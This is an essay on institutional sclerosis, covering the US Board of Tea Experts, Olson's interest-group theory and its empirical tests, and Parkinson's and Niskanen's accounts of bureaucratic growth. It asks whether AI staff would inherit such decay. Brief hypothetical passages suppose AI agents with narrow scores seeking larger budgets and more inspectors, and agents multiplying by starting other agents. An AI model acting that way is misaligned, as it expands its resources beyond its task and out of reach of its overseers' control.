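# Institutional sclerosis and internal rent-seeking in aging organizations, and whether AI staff would inherit them

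## What institutional sclerosis is and what could cause it

Institutional sclerosis is a loss of adaptability and growth in a society or organization that has gone a long time without serious disruption. The economist Mancur Olson introduced the term in 1982 for stable countries in which organized interest groups accumulate, and other writers have since applied the idea to companies and government agencies. In an organization, the supposed symptoms are that managers become hard to remove, administration expands, rules pile up, and new projects take longer to start. Researchers disagree about how common this is and what causes it.

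The disagreement about causes matters in practice now that companies give work to AI agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision. AI staff are agents that do the work, including management, that employees would otherwise do. They would draw no pay and have no careers to protect, so an organization with AI staff should avoid decay if the cause is people looking after themselves. If the cause is something else, the organization may decay much as earlier ones did.

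### A board that outlived its task

In 1897 the United States Congress passed the Tea Importation Act to keep bad tea out of the country. Adulteration was common at the time, and Americans mostly blamed foreign suppliers, according to *A Brief History of Tea* (DeWitt, 2000), a legal history of the Act. The Act created a Board of Tea Experts, seven tasters who met once a year to choose standard samples. Government examiners then compared every arriving lot of tea with the samples, and no importer could accept a shipment without an examiner's certificate.

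In 1938 Congress passed a general food law that covered the safety of tea along with all other food and drink, but tea still needed its own certificate. The House Committee on Commerce noted in *Federal Tea Tasters Repeal Act of 1996* (1996) that by the 1990s tea was the only beverage for which the government had to inspect every shipment. Coffee, and even instant tea, were imported under the general law alone.

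Several administrations tried to close the Board. According to a former White House staff member cited by DeWitt, Richard Nixon's administration wanted to abolish a program in 1970, no matter which, to prove that it could. It cut the Board from the budget, then learned that only Congress could end it. Tea-industry lobbyists fought the repeal bill, and Congress dropped it on the ground that it would save too little. In 1993 Congress settled for making the tea trade pay, by raising the inspection fee from 3.5 to 10 cents per hundred pounds, but because of an oversight in the tariff schedule the customs service kept charging 3.5 cents. Congress then cut off all federal money to the Board for fiscal year 1996. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which ran the program and still had a legal duty to set tea standards, responded by asking for comments on what the standards should be.

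Congress finally repealed the Act in April 1996, but the Board remained on the government's books. It had no members and no budget, according to *After a Century, the Federal Tea Board Is Finally Dead*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason. The FDA removed the Board from its list of standing advisory committees in September 2023, 27 years after the repeal.

### Rents and the people who defend them

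An economist would first guess that somebody in such a case was earning a rent. A rent is income above what it takes to keep a person or resource in its present use. An inspector who would stay in his job for $50,000 a year and receives $60,000 has a rent of $10,000. Rents can also take the form of comfort. In *Firm Age and Performance*, a study of listed American companies, Loderer and Waelchli (2010) count the pursuit of a quieter life as a rent. Rent-seeking is spending effort to gain a larger share of existing wealth instead of producing more.

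People who seek rents together form a distributional coalition, a group that organizes to win a larger share for its members, mostly at others' expense. The tea importers who lobbied for the Board fit this definition only loosely. The program did cost less than $200,000 a year, under a tenth of a cent for each American, so hardly anyone outside the trade had a reason to fight it. But importers paid part of that through the fee, and the economist Ryan Young pointed out in an interview with Reason that there was little American tea-growing industry in the 1890s for the Act to protect. Judging by its spokesman's statements in DeWitt's history, the trade in the 1990s wanted foreign growers warned not to unload poor tea on the United States.

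Managerial entrenchment is the corresponding problem at the top of an organization, where managers make themselves hard to remove or discipline. A chief executive might fill the board of directors with allies, or steer the company into a line of business that only he knows how to run. Long tenure alone does not prove entrenchment, since owners also keep managers who are good at the job.

Loderer and Waelchli apply Olson's idea about nations to firms. They suggest that as a company ages, it may turn into a collection of rent-seeking factions because it cannot solve its collective action problems. In a collective action problem, everyone would be better off if all gave something up, but nobody gains by going first. For example, ten departments might all prefer a company where no budget is padded to one where every budget is, yet none will cut its own budget alone.

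### Age, size and loss of market

A company that has done well for forty years is usually large as well as old, and its original market is usually past its best years. This makes the effects of age, size and market decline easy to confuse.

Aging means time in continuous existence, during which an organization can accumulate habits, rules and long-serving staff. Size means people and assets, and it brings more layers of management and more handoffs between units. Age and size can vary separately, since a start-up can have thousands of employees after three years and a village savings bank may have twenty after a century. Parkinson's law, which holds that administration grows whatever the amount of work, is about size. Loss of market comes from outside the organization. A slide-rule maker that was superbly run in 1970 could still have gone under when pocket calculators arrived. The tea board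 is a convenient example partly because it grew old without growing large or losing a market. It lasted 99 years before the repeal, had only one full-time employee by 1970, and never sold anything.

The separation is harder to make in company data, where even age is awkward to measure. Loderer and Waelchli count the years since a firm's shares were first listed on an exchange, and for part of their sample they also count from incorporation. The company created by the 2000 merger of AOL and Time Warner could be dated from that year, from AOL's listing in 1992 or from Time Warner's in 1964. They follow the usual practice and use 2000, which treats a much older business as one year old. To keep market decline out of the comparison, they measure each firm's profitability as its distance from the industry median in the same year, which removes the effect of a slump common to the whole industry.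 They also hold size constant and, where they have the data, the age and tenure of the managers, because an old firm can have a young chief executive.

Some harmless processes can look like decay. As a company accumulates capital, each additional machine or shop tends to earn less than the one before, so growth slows even when nothing has gone wrong inside the company. Investors also become more certain of what an old company is worth and accept a lower return for holding its shares. It is not obvious that organizations should deteriorate with age at all. Unlike a body, which cannot replace its organs at will, a company can replace its staff, reorganize its departments and learn from its mistakes, so one might expect it to improve over time.

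### Three possible causes

If organizations do decay from within, the cause could be staff members' personal interests, such as pay, security, status or ease. Rent-seeking and entrenchment are ways of pursuing these interests.

Another possible cause is a local objective, which is a unit's or agent's own target or score. Local objectives can diverge from the organization's purpose even if nobody is selfish. For example, a purchasing department that is judged only on the price of parts will buy cheap parts, and another department will pay for the repairs.

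The remaining possibility is a structural cause, where the way an organization is built makes it decay whatever its staff want. For example, Loderer, Stulz and Waelchli (2013) argue in *Limited Managerial Attention and Corporate Aging* that existing assets take up managers' limited attention. As a company accumulates assets, less attention remains for developing new opportunities, so an older firm has fewer opportunities and is less able to create more. If this is right, Tobin's q, a firm's market value divided by the value of its assets, should fall with age, because investors pay for expected growth. Competition should slow the fall, since it forces managers to look for new sources of profit.

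In a later version, *Firm Rigidities and the Decline in Growth Opportunities* (2017), Loderer, Stulz and Waelchli emphasize organization. Running existing assets efficiently requires a more formal and less flexible company, so a well-managed firm will become one. In this account, the rigidity does not come from laziness or greed, and it may not be a mistake, since owners may be right to accept it for a time to do the current work well.

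The three causes overlap, because people set the targets and design the structure. A rough way to tell them apart is to ask what would fix the problem. The cause is personal interest if the problem would disappear once staff wanted nothing for themselves, a local objective if it would disappear once a unit had a better target, and structural if selfless staff with sensible targets would still run into it.

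### One approval step, three explanations

The tea certificate was an approval step that nobody managed to remove until 58 years after the general food law took over its safety purpose. Any one of these causes could have kept it in place.

An examiner whose post exists because of the step has every reason to defend it, and so does the manager whose budget includes the post. Personal interest is therefore the easiest explanation, but the tea board's record suggests another cause. The lobbying that DeWitt describes came from the trade, outside the agency, and the Board's own activities cost about $7,000 a year, a small sum for seven experts.

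A local objective would have been enough to keep tea inspection going, even without self-interest. Robert Dick, who tasted tea for the government from 1947 to 1996, argued in a 1984 interview quoted in Reason that without the Act some exporters would take a chance and ship poor tea. He may well have been sincere, and he may have been right. The examiners rejected fewer than 1 percent of the teas they saw, which could mean either that inspection was useless or that the threat of rejection worked. But inspection would always seem worth keeping to an examiner judging it only by his task of keeping out bad tea, because he does not answer for the importer's delay or for the riskier foods the agency could have inspected with the same money.

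A third explanation is the program's structure. It had separate parts for setting standards, enforcing them and hearing appeals, all based on a statute, so cutting the money for one part left the legal duty intact. Only Congress could repeal the statute, and it had more important matters to deal with. *The Committee to Keep Dick Tasting*, an article in Contingent Magazine for which the historian Ashton Merck went through Nixon's presidential papers on the subject, attributes the Board's survival to bureaucratic inertia, while DeWitt gives more weight to the lobby. The two explanations are compatible, because a weak lobby can win when its opponents have little to gain. After 1996, however, inertia is nearly the only explanation left, because it is hard to see who profited from the entry on the FDA's list or whose target it helped meet.

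Suppose AI agents with no pay, career or retirement had taken over the program's tasting, inspection and management. Personal interest among the staff would disappear as a cause. The importers and their lobbyists would remain, because replacing an organization's employees doesn't change what outsiders want.

If the agents had local objectives, the outcome would depend on how people scored and trained them. An examining agent that scores well whenever no bad tea gets through would recommend keeping the certificate, just as Dick did. The same agent might recommend abolishing it if its score also included delays and the cost of inspection. An agent with the narrower score might even ask for a bigger budget and more inspectors, since both would help it catch bad tea. This would look like ambition from the outside, which is a reason to be cautious about inferring motives from behavior.

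Structural causes would persist under AI staff until someone changed the structure. AI staff could not have repealed the Act any more than Nixon could, and an agent with no instruction to check the list of committees would have left the Board on it. The remedy for both human and AI staff is periodic review. Texas, for example, has a Sunset Advisory Commission that reviews state agencies and recommends closing those that no longer serve a purpose. AI agents might make such reviews cheap enough to run every month, but somebody would have to order them and grant the power to act on them.

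### Why it matters, and what could settle it

Internal decay limits how long a large organization keeps its power. Competitors and political opponents can often wait for a dominant company or ministry to slow down. If personal interest causes the slowdown, AI staff would remove this limit, and a leading position might last far longer than such positions have before. Decay can also take an organization out of its owners' control. A US president, for example, could not close a board of seven tea tasters. Entrenched managers can run a company or agency for their own benefit despite the shareholders or legislature above them, and accumulated rules can block the owners even if nobody intends it.

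Researchers have studied these questions with several kinds of evidence, none of which is enough alone. A theoretical model can show that a cause is sufficient. If an organization of unselfish members stiffens in the model, selfishness is not necessary, although real organizations may work differently. Statistics on many countries or companies show how widespread a pattern is, but old companies differ from young ones in more than age. Natural experiments give stronger evidence of cause and effect, because something outside the researcher's control, such as a new law, affects some companies but not others that are otherwise similar. Archives of rules, budgets and personnel files record the order of events but seldom the motives. Case histories do include motives, or at least what participants claimed, but writers pick cases for their interest, and the tea board became famous because it was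 absurd. Judging how typical it was requires counting. *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (Kaufman, 1976) used counting to test the common opinion that government agencies hardly ever die, comparing the births and deaths of American federal organizations and their death rate with that of businesses. In laboratory tests with AI agents, researchers can fix each agent's instructions and score and then change one at a time, which nobody can do with employees. But a short experiment cannot easily reproduce what decades of accumulated rules and habits do to an organization.

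## Cross-country statistics on Olson's distributional coalitions

Mancur Olson's theory of national decline starts from the observation that people seldom contribute to a benefit they would receive anyway. He developed this point in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) and applied it to whole economies in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982). Economists and political scientists have since tested the theory on the American states and on samples of countries. Most of the cross-country tests find slower growth where political stability has lasted longer, but researchers disagree about whether interest groups are the reason.

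### Why small groups organize first

A lobby that wins a tariff raises the price every firm in the industry can charge, including firms that gave the lobby nothing. Each firm is tempted to be a free rider, taking the benefit and leaving the cost to others. Whether any firm pays depends on how the benefit is divided among the firms. *Political Institutions, Public Policy and Economic Growth* (Lane and Ersson, 1986) restates Olson's minimum condition, which can be written as F × V > C, where V is the gain to the whole group, F is one member's share of that gain, and C is the cost of obtaining it. If the condition holds for even one member, that member does better by paying the whole cost than by going without.

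Suppose a tariff would be worth $10 million to an industry and the campaign for it costs $100,000. In an industry of five equal firms, each would gain $2 million, so any one of them could sensibly pay for the whole campaign. With 10,000 equal farms, each would gain $1,000, so none would pay for the whole campaign. A farmer would also see little point in giving a fair share of $10, because the campaign will succeed or fail regardless.

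Small groups can also see more easily who is not contributing, but their members don't always share the burden fairly. Olson thought a large member may contribute while the others ride free, which he called the exploitation of the great by the small. *The Rise and Decline of Mancur Olson's View* (Rosser, 2007) recounts that Olson saw an example in NATO, where the larger countries seemed to carry a disproportionate share of the burden.

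A large group can still organize if it has selective incentives, which are rewards that only contributors receive or penalties that only non-contributors suffer. *Explaining the Rain*, Heckelman's (2007) review of research on Olson's theory, mentions cheap insurance for members as a reward and ostracism as a penalty. Olson's *Resources* magazine article, *Why Both the Right and the Left Have Failed*, also lists the union shop, which obliges a company's workers to join the union.

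Such arrangements are hard to set up, so a large group may wait decades for an able leader and a favorable moment. Olson's favorite example was the young Jimmy Hoffa, later head of the Teamsters union, who organized the workers at a warehouse on a hot day when a large shipment of ripe strawberries had to leave for the shops immediately.

### Why stable societies accumulate groups

Once a group has organized, it tends to last. Its officers would lose their jobs and power if it closed, and selective incentives keep its members in. If new groups keep forming and old ones seldom dissolve, a peaceful country will have more of them every decade.

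In Olson's account, only violent upheaval reliably removes distributional coalitions. Totalitarian rule and then Allied occupation destroyed the interest groups of Germany and Japan, and both countries had economic miracles after 1945. South Korea and Taiwan grew fast because Japan, as the colonial power, had not let them develop independent organizations. Britain had gone longest without invasion or revolution, and it grew more slowly than any other developed democracy. As Heckelman explains, repeated upheaval doesn't help, because constant instability creates new opportunities for rent-seeking. The theory therefore predicts the fastest growth where upheaval is recent and people expect lasting stability.

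As distributional coalitions accumulate, they damage an economy in two ways. They win subsidies, tax loopholes and monopoly prices, which make the economy less efficient at any given moment. They also slow its adaptation, which is what would lower the growth rate year after year. A cartel or a union decides more slowly than the firms or workers that belong to it, because its members must first agree among themselves. The delay holds up the use of new machines or keeps people in a declining industry when a growing one could use them.

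### How much damage a coalition will accept

Olson's central calculation explains why these groups seek transfers even when the country as a whole loses by them. Let *s* be the share of national income that a coalition's members earn. They want a policy that would bring them a gain *G* at other people's expense and would lower national income by *L*. If everyone bears the loss in proportion to income, the coalition's part of it is *sL*, so its members come out ahead whenever

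G > sL, which is the same as L < G/s.

A coalition with 1 percent of national income has an *s* of 0.01, so it profits from a policy as long as the social loss is less than 100 times its gain. A tariff that brings the coalition's members $10 million still benefits them if it costs the country $900 million, because their share of that cost is $9 million.

The same arithmetic discourages narrow groups from working for growth. For example, a coalition that pays for a campaign to reform the ports bears the whole cost but receives only the fraction *s* of the benefit. If *s* is 1 percent, the reform must bring the country more than 100 times what the campaign costs for the coalition to gain on net.

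A group has an encompassing interest when it is so large a part of the whole that it bears much of any damage it does. If *s* is 50 percent, the group will refuse any policy whose social loss is more than twice its own gain, so it would turn down the tariff if it cost the nation $20 million. Olson thought some organizations in Scandinavia and West Germany came close to this. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), he extended the idea to rulers after reading about a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. A warlord who holds a territory and lives on its taxes loses revenue if he ruins its farmers, so he has a selfish reason to limit what he takes from them.

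The factor of 100 is the most damage a coalition would tolerate, and real coalitions could do far less. But a group with a tiny *s* has little reason to look for a less harmful way of getting the same gain.

### Tests on the American states

The U.S. states make a convenient sample because they share a federal government and its economic policies. Olson measured a state's age from statehood, but he dated the former Confederate states from the end of the Civil War because he argued that Reconstruction had rebuilt their institutions. He found that older states had more union members and grew more slowly, and that states with more union members had slower income growth. Using a different starting date for the South was a judgment call that suited his theory. Rosser notes that when Olson later tried to fit the South into the framework, he also had to bring in transportation and social peculiarities.

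Olson's figures came from the 1960s. *Does Economic Sclerosis Set in With Age?* (Oates and Wallis, 1988) repeated the test with a panel that followed the same states through the twentieth century. Younger states had relatively large governments, the opposite of what one would expect if coalitions need time to win public spending. The panel also gave no convincing evidence that older states grew more slowly, other things being equal.

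One version of the test did support Olson, but only when Oates and Wallis made the strong assumption that the forces in his theory caused all population movement. A state's economy grows when people move in. Olson's theory explains the difference in growth if workers leave Ohio for Arizona because entrenched unions and trade associations have closed off the good jobs in Ohio, but not if they leave for the weather. Oates and Wallis considered the two kinds of migration very hard to separate.

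Union membership is also a narrow measure of interest groups. In 1988, the political scientists Virginia Gray and David Lowery measured the groups more thoroughly and found effects quite different from what Olson expected. Paul Brace and Youssef Cohen objected that the revised model misspecified what determines a state's growth, and the four debated this in *How much do interest groups influence state economic growth?* (1989). The result for the states evidently depends a good deal on the measure and the model.

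### Tests across countries

Olson's theory had more support among the rich countries. Lane and Ersson compared growth between 1960 and 1983 in the 24 members of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich market economies. They measured stability with the economist Kwang Choi's index of how long a country had kept its political structure intact.

Growth varied far more from year to year within countries than between them. Institutions hardly change from one year to the next, so Olson's theory could at most explain long-run averages. Even those were only moderately stable, with a correlation of 0.52 between a country's average growth in 1961–70 and in 1971–83.

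Lane and Ersson then tried to predict average growth rates. Poorer countries grew faster, but income in 1957 alone explained less than half of the variation. Adding Choi's index improved the prediction considerably, and the index mattered more than starting income. It remained important after they controlled for public spending and the size of the service sector, and it was the best single predictor they tried.

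The measures of actual groups did much worse. Union membership had only a slight negative relation to growth after adjusting for starting income, and almost none by the 1970s. Olson's idea of encompassing interests implies a U-shaped curve, with the slowest growth at middle levels of union membership, but this pattern appeared only in the 1960s and only if the sample included Spain and Portugal, where authoritarian governments had produced high membership. Lane and Ersson counted the overall result as confirming Olson, and then asked what sclerosis was if neither unions nor wealth accounted for it.

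Later researchers counted interest groups directly. *Special-Interest Groups and Growth* (Wilson, Coates and Heckelman, 2011) uses counts from 86 countries at two points in time, for 169 observations in all. Countries with more groups had slower growth in both capital and productivity. This is stronger support for Olson than a correlation with age, because the study measures the groups he blamed. However, a count gives a small guild the same weight as a national union confederation unless the researcher adjusts for size.

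Most of this evidence compares different countries, while Olson's claim is about what happens to one country as it ages. In *Interest Groups and Economic Performance*, Horgos and Zimmermann (2009) followed Germany from 1973 to 2006 using its official lobby list. They report that the number of registered groups had an important impact on growth and inflation. With only one country, it is hard to separate the effect of lobbies from other changes over those 33 years, such as reunification.

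Interest groups may also do some good. *Interest Groups and the "Rise and Decline" of Growth* (Heckelman and Wilson, 2014) found, in a panel of countries, that growth was steadier where there were more interest groups. This could be because groups that block useful changes also block some reckless ones.

Reviewers disagree about how well this literature supports Olson. Heckelman examined more than 50 works, including regressions and single-country case studies, and concluded that they generally, though not universally, support institutional sclerosis. Bischoff (2007), in *Model uncertainty, political learning, and institutions*, called the support limited. They differ partly because the evidence varies by claim. Bischoff divides the theory into three steps: stability multiplies groups, the groups make policy more rigid, and rigid policy slows growth. Most studies skip the intermediate steps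 and relate stability directly to growth, and most of those find the negative relation that Olson predicted. Tests of whether stability produces more groups gave mixed results that depended on the definition of stability. Most studies available in 2007 that related the number of groups to growth found weak support or none.

Hager's *Special Interest Groups and Growth* (2020) uses meta-regression, a statistical analysis of earlier studies' results, to test whether differences in study design explain why those results disagree. Hager suggests that Olson's theory is too broad and complex for econometric methods to cover, and that a proper test would also have to examine a country's other institutions.

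### Other things that come with age

The age of a political system is a poor measure of the number of groups in it. *Interest associations and economic growth* (Unger and van Waarden, 1999) compiles counts from several countries and shows that the numbers did not keep rising. The number of trade unions peaked in 1920 in Britain, 1931 in Sweden and 1932 in the Netherlands. By 1985, mergers and closures had reduced the British number to a quarter of its peak and the Swedish number to 37 percent. In the United States, the number of trade associations seems to have leveled off at about 1,400.

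War did not reliably eliminate interest groups. In a study of business associations in nine countries, the average West German association was 67 years old in 1985, counting its direct predecessors, compared with 58 in Britain and 49 in Canada. The Nazi government had dissolved or absorbed many voluntary associations, but their members set them up again after 1945, sometimes in nearly the same pattern. Wars also led to new groups, because governments organizing industry for the war effort wanted somebody to negotiate with. In the Netherlands, Canada and the United States, the founding of trade associations peaked between 1915 and 1919.

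A defender of Olson can accept many of these numbers. Mergers make unions more encompassing because each then represents a larger share of the country, and the average British union grew from about 1,300 members in the 1890s to nearly 27,000 in the early 1980s. An association that reopened after the war might also have lost the political connections that once made it dangerous. But if stable societies turn narrow groups into broad ones, sclerosis should eventually ease with age, which is hard to reconcile with Britain's place as Olson's main example. Lane and Ersson report that critics complain one can always save the theory in this way, by adding a hypothesis for each awkward case.

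Catch-up growth is the best-known rival explanation. A country that has lost factories and railways in a war gets a high return from each one it rebuilds, so it grows fast until its capital is back to a normal level. Germany and France would have outgrown Britain after 1945 even if every lobby had survived. Lane and Ersson removed part of this effect by controlling for income in 1957, and Choi's index still mattered. Yet West Germany grew by less than 3.3 percent a year on average over 1961–83, which put it in the slowest group of countries along with Britain and the United States. Catch-up explains this timing more easily. If the German miracle came from clearing away coalitions, it wore off within about fifteen years, which seems soon for a process that Olson described as very slow.

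The small number of countries makes it difficult to choose between such explanations. Only five of the 24 OECD members averaged more than 5 percent a year over the period: Greece, Japan, Portugal, Spain and Turkey. All five had started out poor, and each had seen war, dictatorship or a military coup within living memory, so a regression can do little to show which feature caused their growth. Choi's index also includes a measure of when a country modernized, so long stability and early industrialization are correlated in the data almost by construction. Cameron (1988), in *Distributional coalitions and other sources of economic stagnation*, preferred to explain a country's growth by its changing position in the world economy and how its government responds.

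Bischoff offers an alternative explanation that predicts the same slow growth in stable democracies without any coalitions. Neither voters nor politicians fully understand how the economy works, so they cannot identify the right policy by reasoning alone. Instead, parties propose experiments in their platforms, and voters choose among them. This search is path-dependent, because what parties can try next depends on what they have tried before. Bischoff argues that a long-stable country starts from a worse position when conditions change and therefore more often fails to adjust. Lobbies may still do harm, but growth would suffer even if there were no lobbies and voters and politicians wanted nothing for themselves.

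### Britain after 1979 and Olson's later view

Margaret Thatcher became prime minister in 1979, three years before Olson published his book, which used Britain as its leading case. Her governments broke the power of several interest groups and privatized much of the country's state-owned industry, without an invasion or a revolution. Rosser thinks this weakens the claim that stable democracies must stagnate.

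Thatcher's Britain counts against the idea that decline is inevitable, but it is compatible with Olson's mechanism, because he never said that war was the only cure. In Resources he pointed out that growth had also followed when the German states joined their markets in a nineteenth-century customs union, and when the six founders of the European Common Market did the same in the 1960s. A guild that controls one town's market loses that control when customers can buy from the next town, and it cannot quickly organize a lobby large enough for the new jurisdiction. Olson also thought that national leaders could repeal special-interest laws if enough people accepted his diagnosis.

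Olson largely avoided the British case in his later work. His last book, *Power and Prosperity*, published after he died in 1998, kept the idea that accumulating groups can bring a democracy to stagnation, but put more weight on the quality of institutions, especially on whether a government protects property, enforces contracts and refrains from plundering its citizens. Olson had earlier described the economic cost of stable democracy, but he now treated democratic rights as a foundation of long-run growth.

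*Measuring Mancur Olson* (Evan and Bolotov, 2021) tested Olson's claim, made in a 1996 lecture, that differences in countries' development are due to their institutions, policies and culture. Using data on 154 countries from 1980 to 2014, it found that these factors explained development about as well as conventional economic variables did. The result supports Olson's later view but doesn't test sclerosis, since a country can have bad institutions from its founding.

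### What the theory assumes about motive

Olson's calculation includes the coalition's share, *s*, only because it assumes that members ignore losses that fall on other people. If they gave everyone's gains and losses the same weight as their own, they would see no net gain in a transfer and would reject any policy that lowered national income. A selfish group also becomes more careful about lowering national income as *s* grows, so increasing its share can have some of the same effect as changing its motives.

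Other steps in the argument depend on motive in different ways. Officers who keep an association alive to protect their jobs act from self-interest, but bargaining among members would delay decisions even if every negotiator were selfless. Most large groups fail to organize because individuals free ride, putting their own money ahead of the group's gain. People devoted to their group and indifferent to everyone else would pay their dues without selective incentives, so they would form coalitions faster than Olson's members do. Those coalitions would be just as willing to impose losses on outsiders.

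The share in Olson's calculation might be a member's income, but it might equally be a department's budget or the score of an agent that cares about nothing else. The statistics can't be used to distinguish these cases, because the recorded figures for a country's age, number of groups and growth rate would be the same whether the groups' members were working for their own pay or for a cause.

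## Headcount and budget records on the growth of administration

Government departments publish how many people they employ and how much money they receive, so anyone can check whether administration grows. A department's workload is much harder to measure, and without that figure an increase in staff could mean either decay or new duties. Most research on the question starts from one of two theories. Parkinson's law, which a historian proposed half in jest in 1955, explains why the number of officials grows. The economist William Niskanen's 1968 model explains why a government bureau might get a larger budget than its work is worth.

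### Parkinson's two premises

In *Parkinson's Law*, an essay for The Economist, Parkinson (1955) claimed that the number of officials in a department is unrelated to the amount of work, and that the staff would grow at much the same rate even if the work disappeared.

Parkinson's first premise is that an official wants more subordinates but no rivals. He imagined a civil servant, A, who feels overworked, perhaps only because he is middle-aged and tiring. A could share the work with a colleague, B, but B would then compete with him for promotion when their superior retires. So A asks for two subordinates, because one alone would be nearly his equal and his obvious successor, while two will keep each other in order. When they too complain of overwork, each gets two assistants, and seven people now do what A did alone.

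The second premise is that officials make work for each other. One of the seven receives a letter and decides that it belongs to another. The second official drafts a reply, a third amends it, and so on up to A. He deletes the additions, corrects the grammar and ends up with the reply he would have written by himself, although everyone has been busy and he goes home later than ever.

Only the first premise is about personal interest. If A didn't care about promotion, he would accept B as a colleague and the department would have two officials. The second premise applies to conscientious people as well, and it would apply to AI agents if every document had to pass through several of them.

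On its own, the work that employees create for each other would make a department grow without limit only if each new employee created at least as much work as they completed. That is more likely in a large department, where there are more people to consult. Suppose a department has enough real work for 10 people, and each employee creates a fifth of a full-time job for colleagues. If its head hires only to relieve overwork, the department will stop growing at 12.5 people, who create 2.5 jobs' worth of work for each other. If each employee created half a job, it would stop at 20.

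Parkinson also gave a formula for the number of new staff, *x*, that a department needs each year:

x = (2kᵐ + p)/n

Here *k* is the number of staff who seek promotion by appointing subordinates, *m* is the number of hours the department spends answering minutes (notes between officials), *p* is the number of years between an official's appointment and retirement, and *n* is the number of units the department administers. The percentage growth is *x* divided by the previous year's total staff, multiplied by 100. Parkinson said it would always be between 5.17 and 6.56 percent.

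The formula is a joke, but the essay's staff counts are serious. The formula raises a number of people to the power of a number of hours and then adds a number of years, and a blog post titled *Parkinson's Law – a correction* (2023) calls it nonsense because its units don't match. It also doesn't keep the result within the stated range. If *k* is 10, *m* is 4, *p* is 40 and *n* is 100, the department needs about 200 new people a year, whether it already employs 50 or 5,000. In the preface to the book version, *Parkinson's Law* (1957), Parkinson thanked a mathematician whose science, he said, occasionally blinds the reader.

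### The Admiralty and the Colonial Office

Parkinson began with the Admiralty, the department that ran the Royal Navy, because he thought its responsibilities were easy to measure.

| | 1914 | 1928 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital ships in commission | 62 | 20 | −67.7% |
| Officers and men | 146,000 | 100,000 | −31.5% |
| Dockyard workers | 57,000 | 62,439 | +9.5% |
| Dockyard officials and clerks | 3,249 | 4,558 | +40.3% |
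| Admiralty officials | 2,000 | 3,569 | +78.5% |

The navy had one Admiralty official for every 73 officers and men in 1914, and one for every 28 in 1928. Aircraft and submarines may have made it more complicated to run, but Parkinson argued that new technology would have added mainly technical staff in the dockyards, where the number of officials rose by only 40 percent. He concluded that for every new foreman or engineer in Portsmouth there had to be two more clerks in London. His figures don't support this, because he compared percentages of different totals. The Admiralty gained 1,569 officials and the dockyards gained 1,309 officials and clerks, so the Admiralty added about 1.2 for every one in the dockyards. New weapons can also create work at headquarters, where officials have to order them, pay for them and decide how to use them.

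Two counts cannot show whether growth was steady, and these fall on either side of the First World War, which could have caused a single, lasting increase in staff. Parkinson also mentioned an Admiralty staff of 8,118 in 1935. By his method, that would mean peacetime growth of 18 percent a year since 1928, about three times what his law allows. The 1928 and 1935 figures probably count different groups of people. In the book, he added that changes such as the Fleet Air Arm, the navy's air force, make it difficult to compare years.

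Parkinson considered the Colonial Office a better case, because its work was more purely administrative and the empire was in decline. It had 372 officials in 1935, 450 in 1939, 817 in 1943, 1,139 in 1947 and 1,661 in 1954. Leaving out the war, he calculated growth of 5.24 percent a year for 1935–39 and 6.55 percent for 1947–54, and noted that these rates were similar to the Admiralty's 5.6 percent. But more than half of the total increase came between 1939 and 1947, the years he left out.

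The similarity also depends on his arithmetic. He divided each total increase by the number of years and the starting staff, which overstates annual growth, especially over a long period. Compound annual rates are 4.2 percent for the Admiralty and 4.9 and 5.5 percent for the Colonial Office, and two of the three fall below the range he called invariable.

The Colonial Office also had new duties. *Book Reviews* (1956), in *Public Administration*, pointed out that Palestine was the only territory the Office had given up since Ceylon's independence act of 1947, so its responsibilities had hardly shrunk by 1954. Partial self-government made more work, because the Office had to draft constitutions and consider how each decision affected a more complicated relationship. The reviewer attributed most of the growth to Britain's new role in colonial development, which required financial aid, research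 committees and scientific advisers. The regional departments, which had done almost all the Office's work in 1925, had since increased only from eight to nine.

This explains the figures at least as well as Parkinson's law does, though it doesn't rule the law out. An ambitious official can also propose new duties to get more staff. Telling the two explanations apart would require a measure of the work, such as the number of cases handled, and Parkinson had none for the Colonial Office.

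### When promotion makes a staff grow

Whether Parkinson's first premise leads to growth depends on how often officials win promotion and how many subordinates each promotion brings. Klimek, Hanel and Thurner (2008), in *Parkinson's Law Quantified*, worked this out in a model of people flowing through an administration. Everyone enters as a subordinate. Each year a subordinate has a probability *p* of promotion (a different *p* from Parkinson's), and each promotion brings in *r* new subordinates. Everyone also has a probability *γ* of quitting, and those who stay retire after a fixed number of years. The staff is then multiplied each year by

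λ = (1 − γ + (r − 1)p)(1 − q),

where *q* is the share of subordinates who have reached retirement. The term (r − 1)p is there because a promotion takes one person out of the subordinate ranks and adds *r*. If λ is greater than 1, the staff grows exponentially, and if it is less than 1, the staff shrinks.

The staff grows if the average entrant brings in more than one new employee during a career. When each promotion brings two subordinates, this happens if more than half of all entrants are eventually promoted. With 40-year careers and 1 percent of staff quitting each year, the promotion rate must exceed about 2.2 percent a year. If careers lasted only 30 years at the same rate, about 43 percent of entrants would be promoted and the staff would shrink. If each promotion brought only one subordinate, the staff could never grow, because some people always leave without being promoted. Parkinson's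 law therefore depends on his claim that the official he calls A must have two subordinates.

Klimek and colleagues did not estimate these rates from a real department's records. Their model also assumes that every promotion creates new posts. In many organizations, a promoted official instead fills a vacancy and takes over the existing staff, so growth can be zero however ambitious the officials are.

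Rationing promotions might stop the growth, but it could also make the staff less effective. In a separate simulation, Klimek and colleagues assumed that officials still in subordinate positions after 25 years become frustrated and do worse work. Under that assumption, earlier retirement improves efficiency up to a point, because it opens positions for younger people. They based the assumed efficiency scores on Parkinson's humorous account of an official's career, so the simulation doesn't measure how large the effect of frustration is. The effect depends on officials' personal interest in promotion, since staff who didn't care about it wouldn't mind waiting.

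The growth equation has no term for motives or for the amount of work. It gives the same result whether A demands two subordinates out of ambition or a staffing rule gives two to every manager. AI agents that can start other agents would also fit the model, except that they don't quit or retire. Their number would stay bounded only if somebody shut down old agents or limited how many new ones they could start.

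### Niskanen's budget-maximizing bureau

Economists used to assume that government officials selflessly corrected market failures, according to *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013), an article on the political science blog The Monkey Cage. Niskanen (1968), in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, assumed instead that the head of a bureau tries to get the largest possible budget. He reasoned that salary, perquisites, reputation, power and patronage all increase with the budget, as does the ease of managing or changing the bureau. The model doesn't require selfishness, because he expected officials who mainly wanted to make changes in the public interest to maximize their budgets too.

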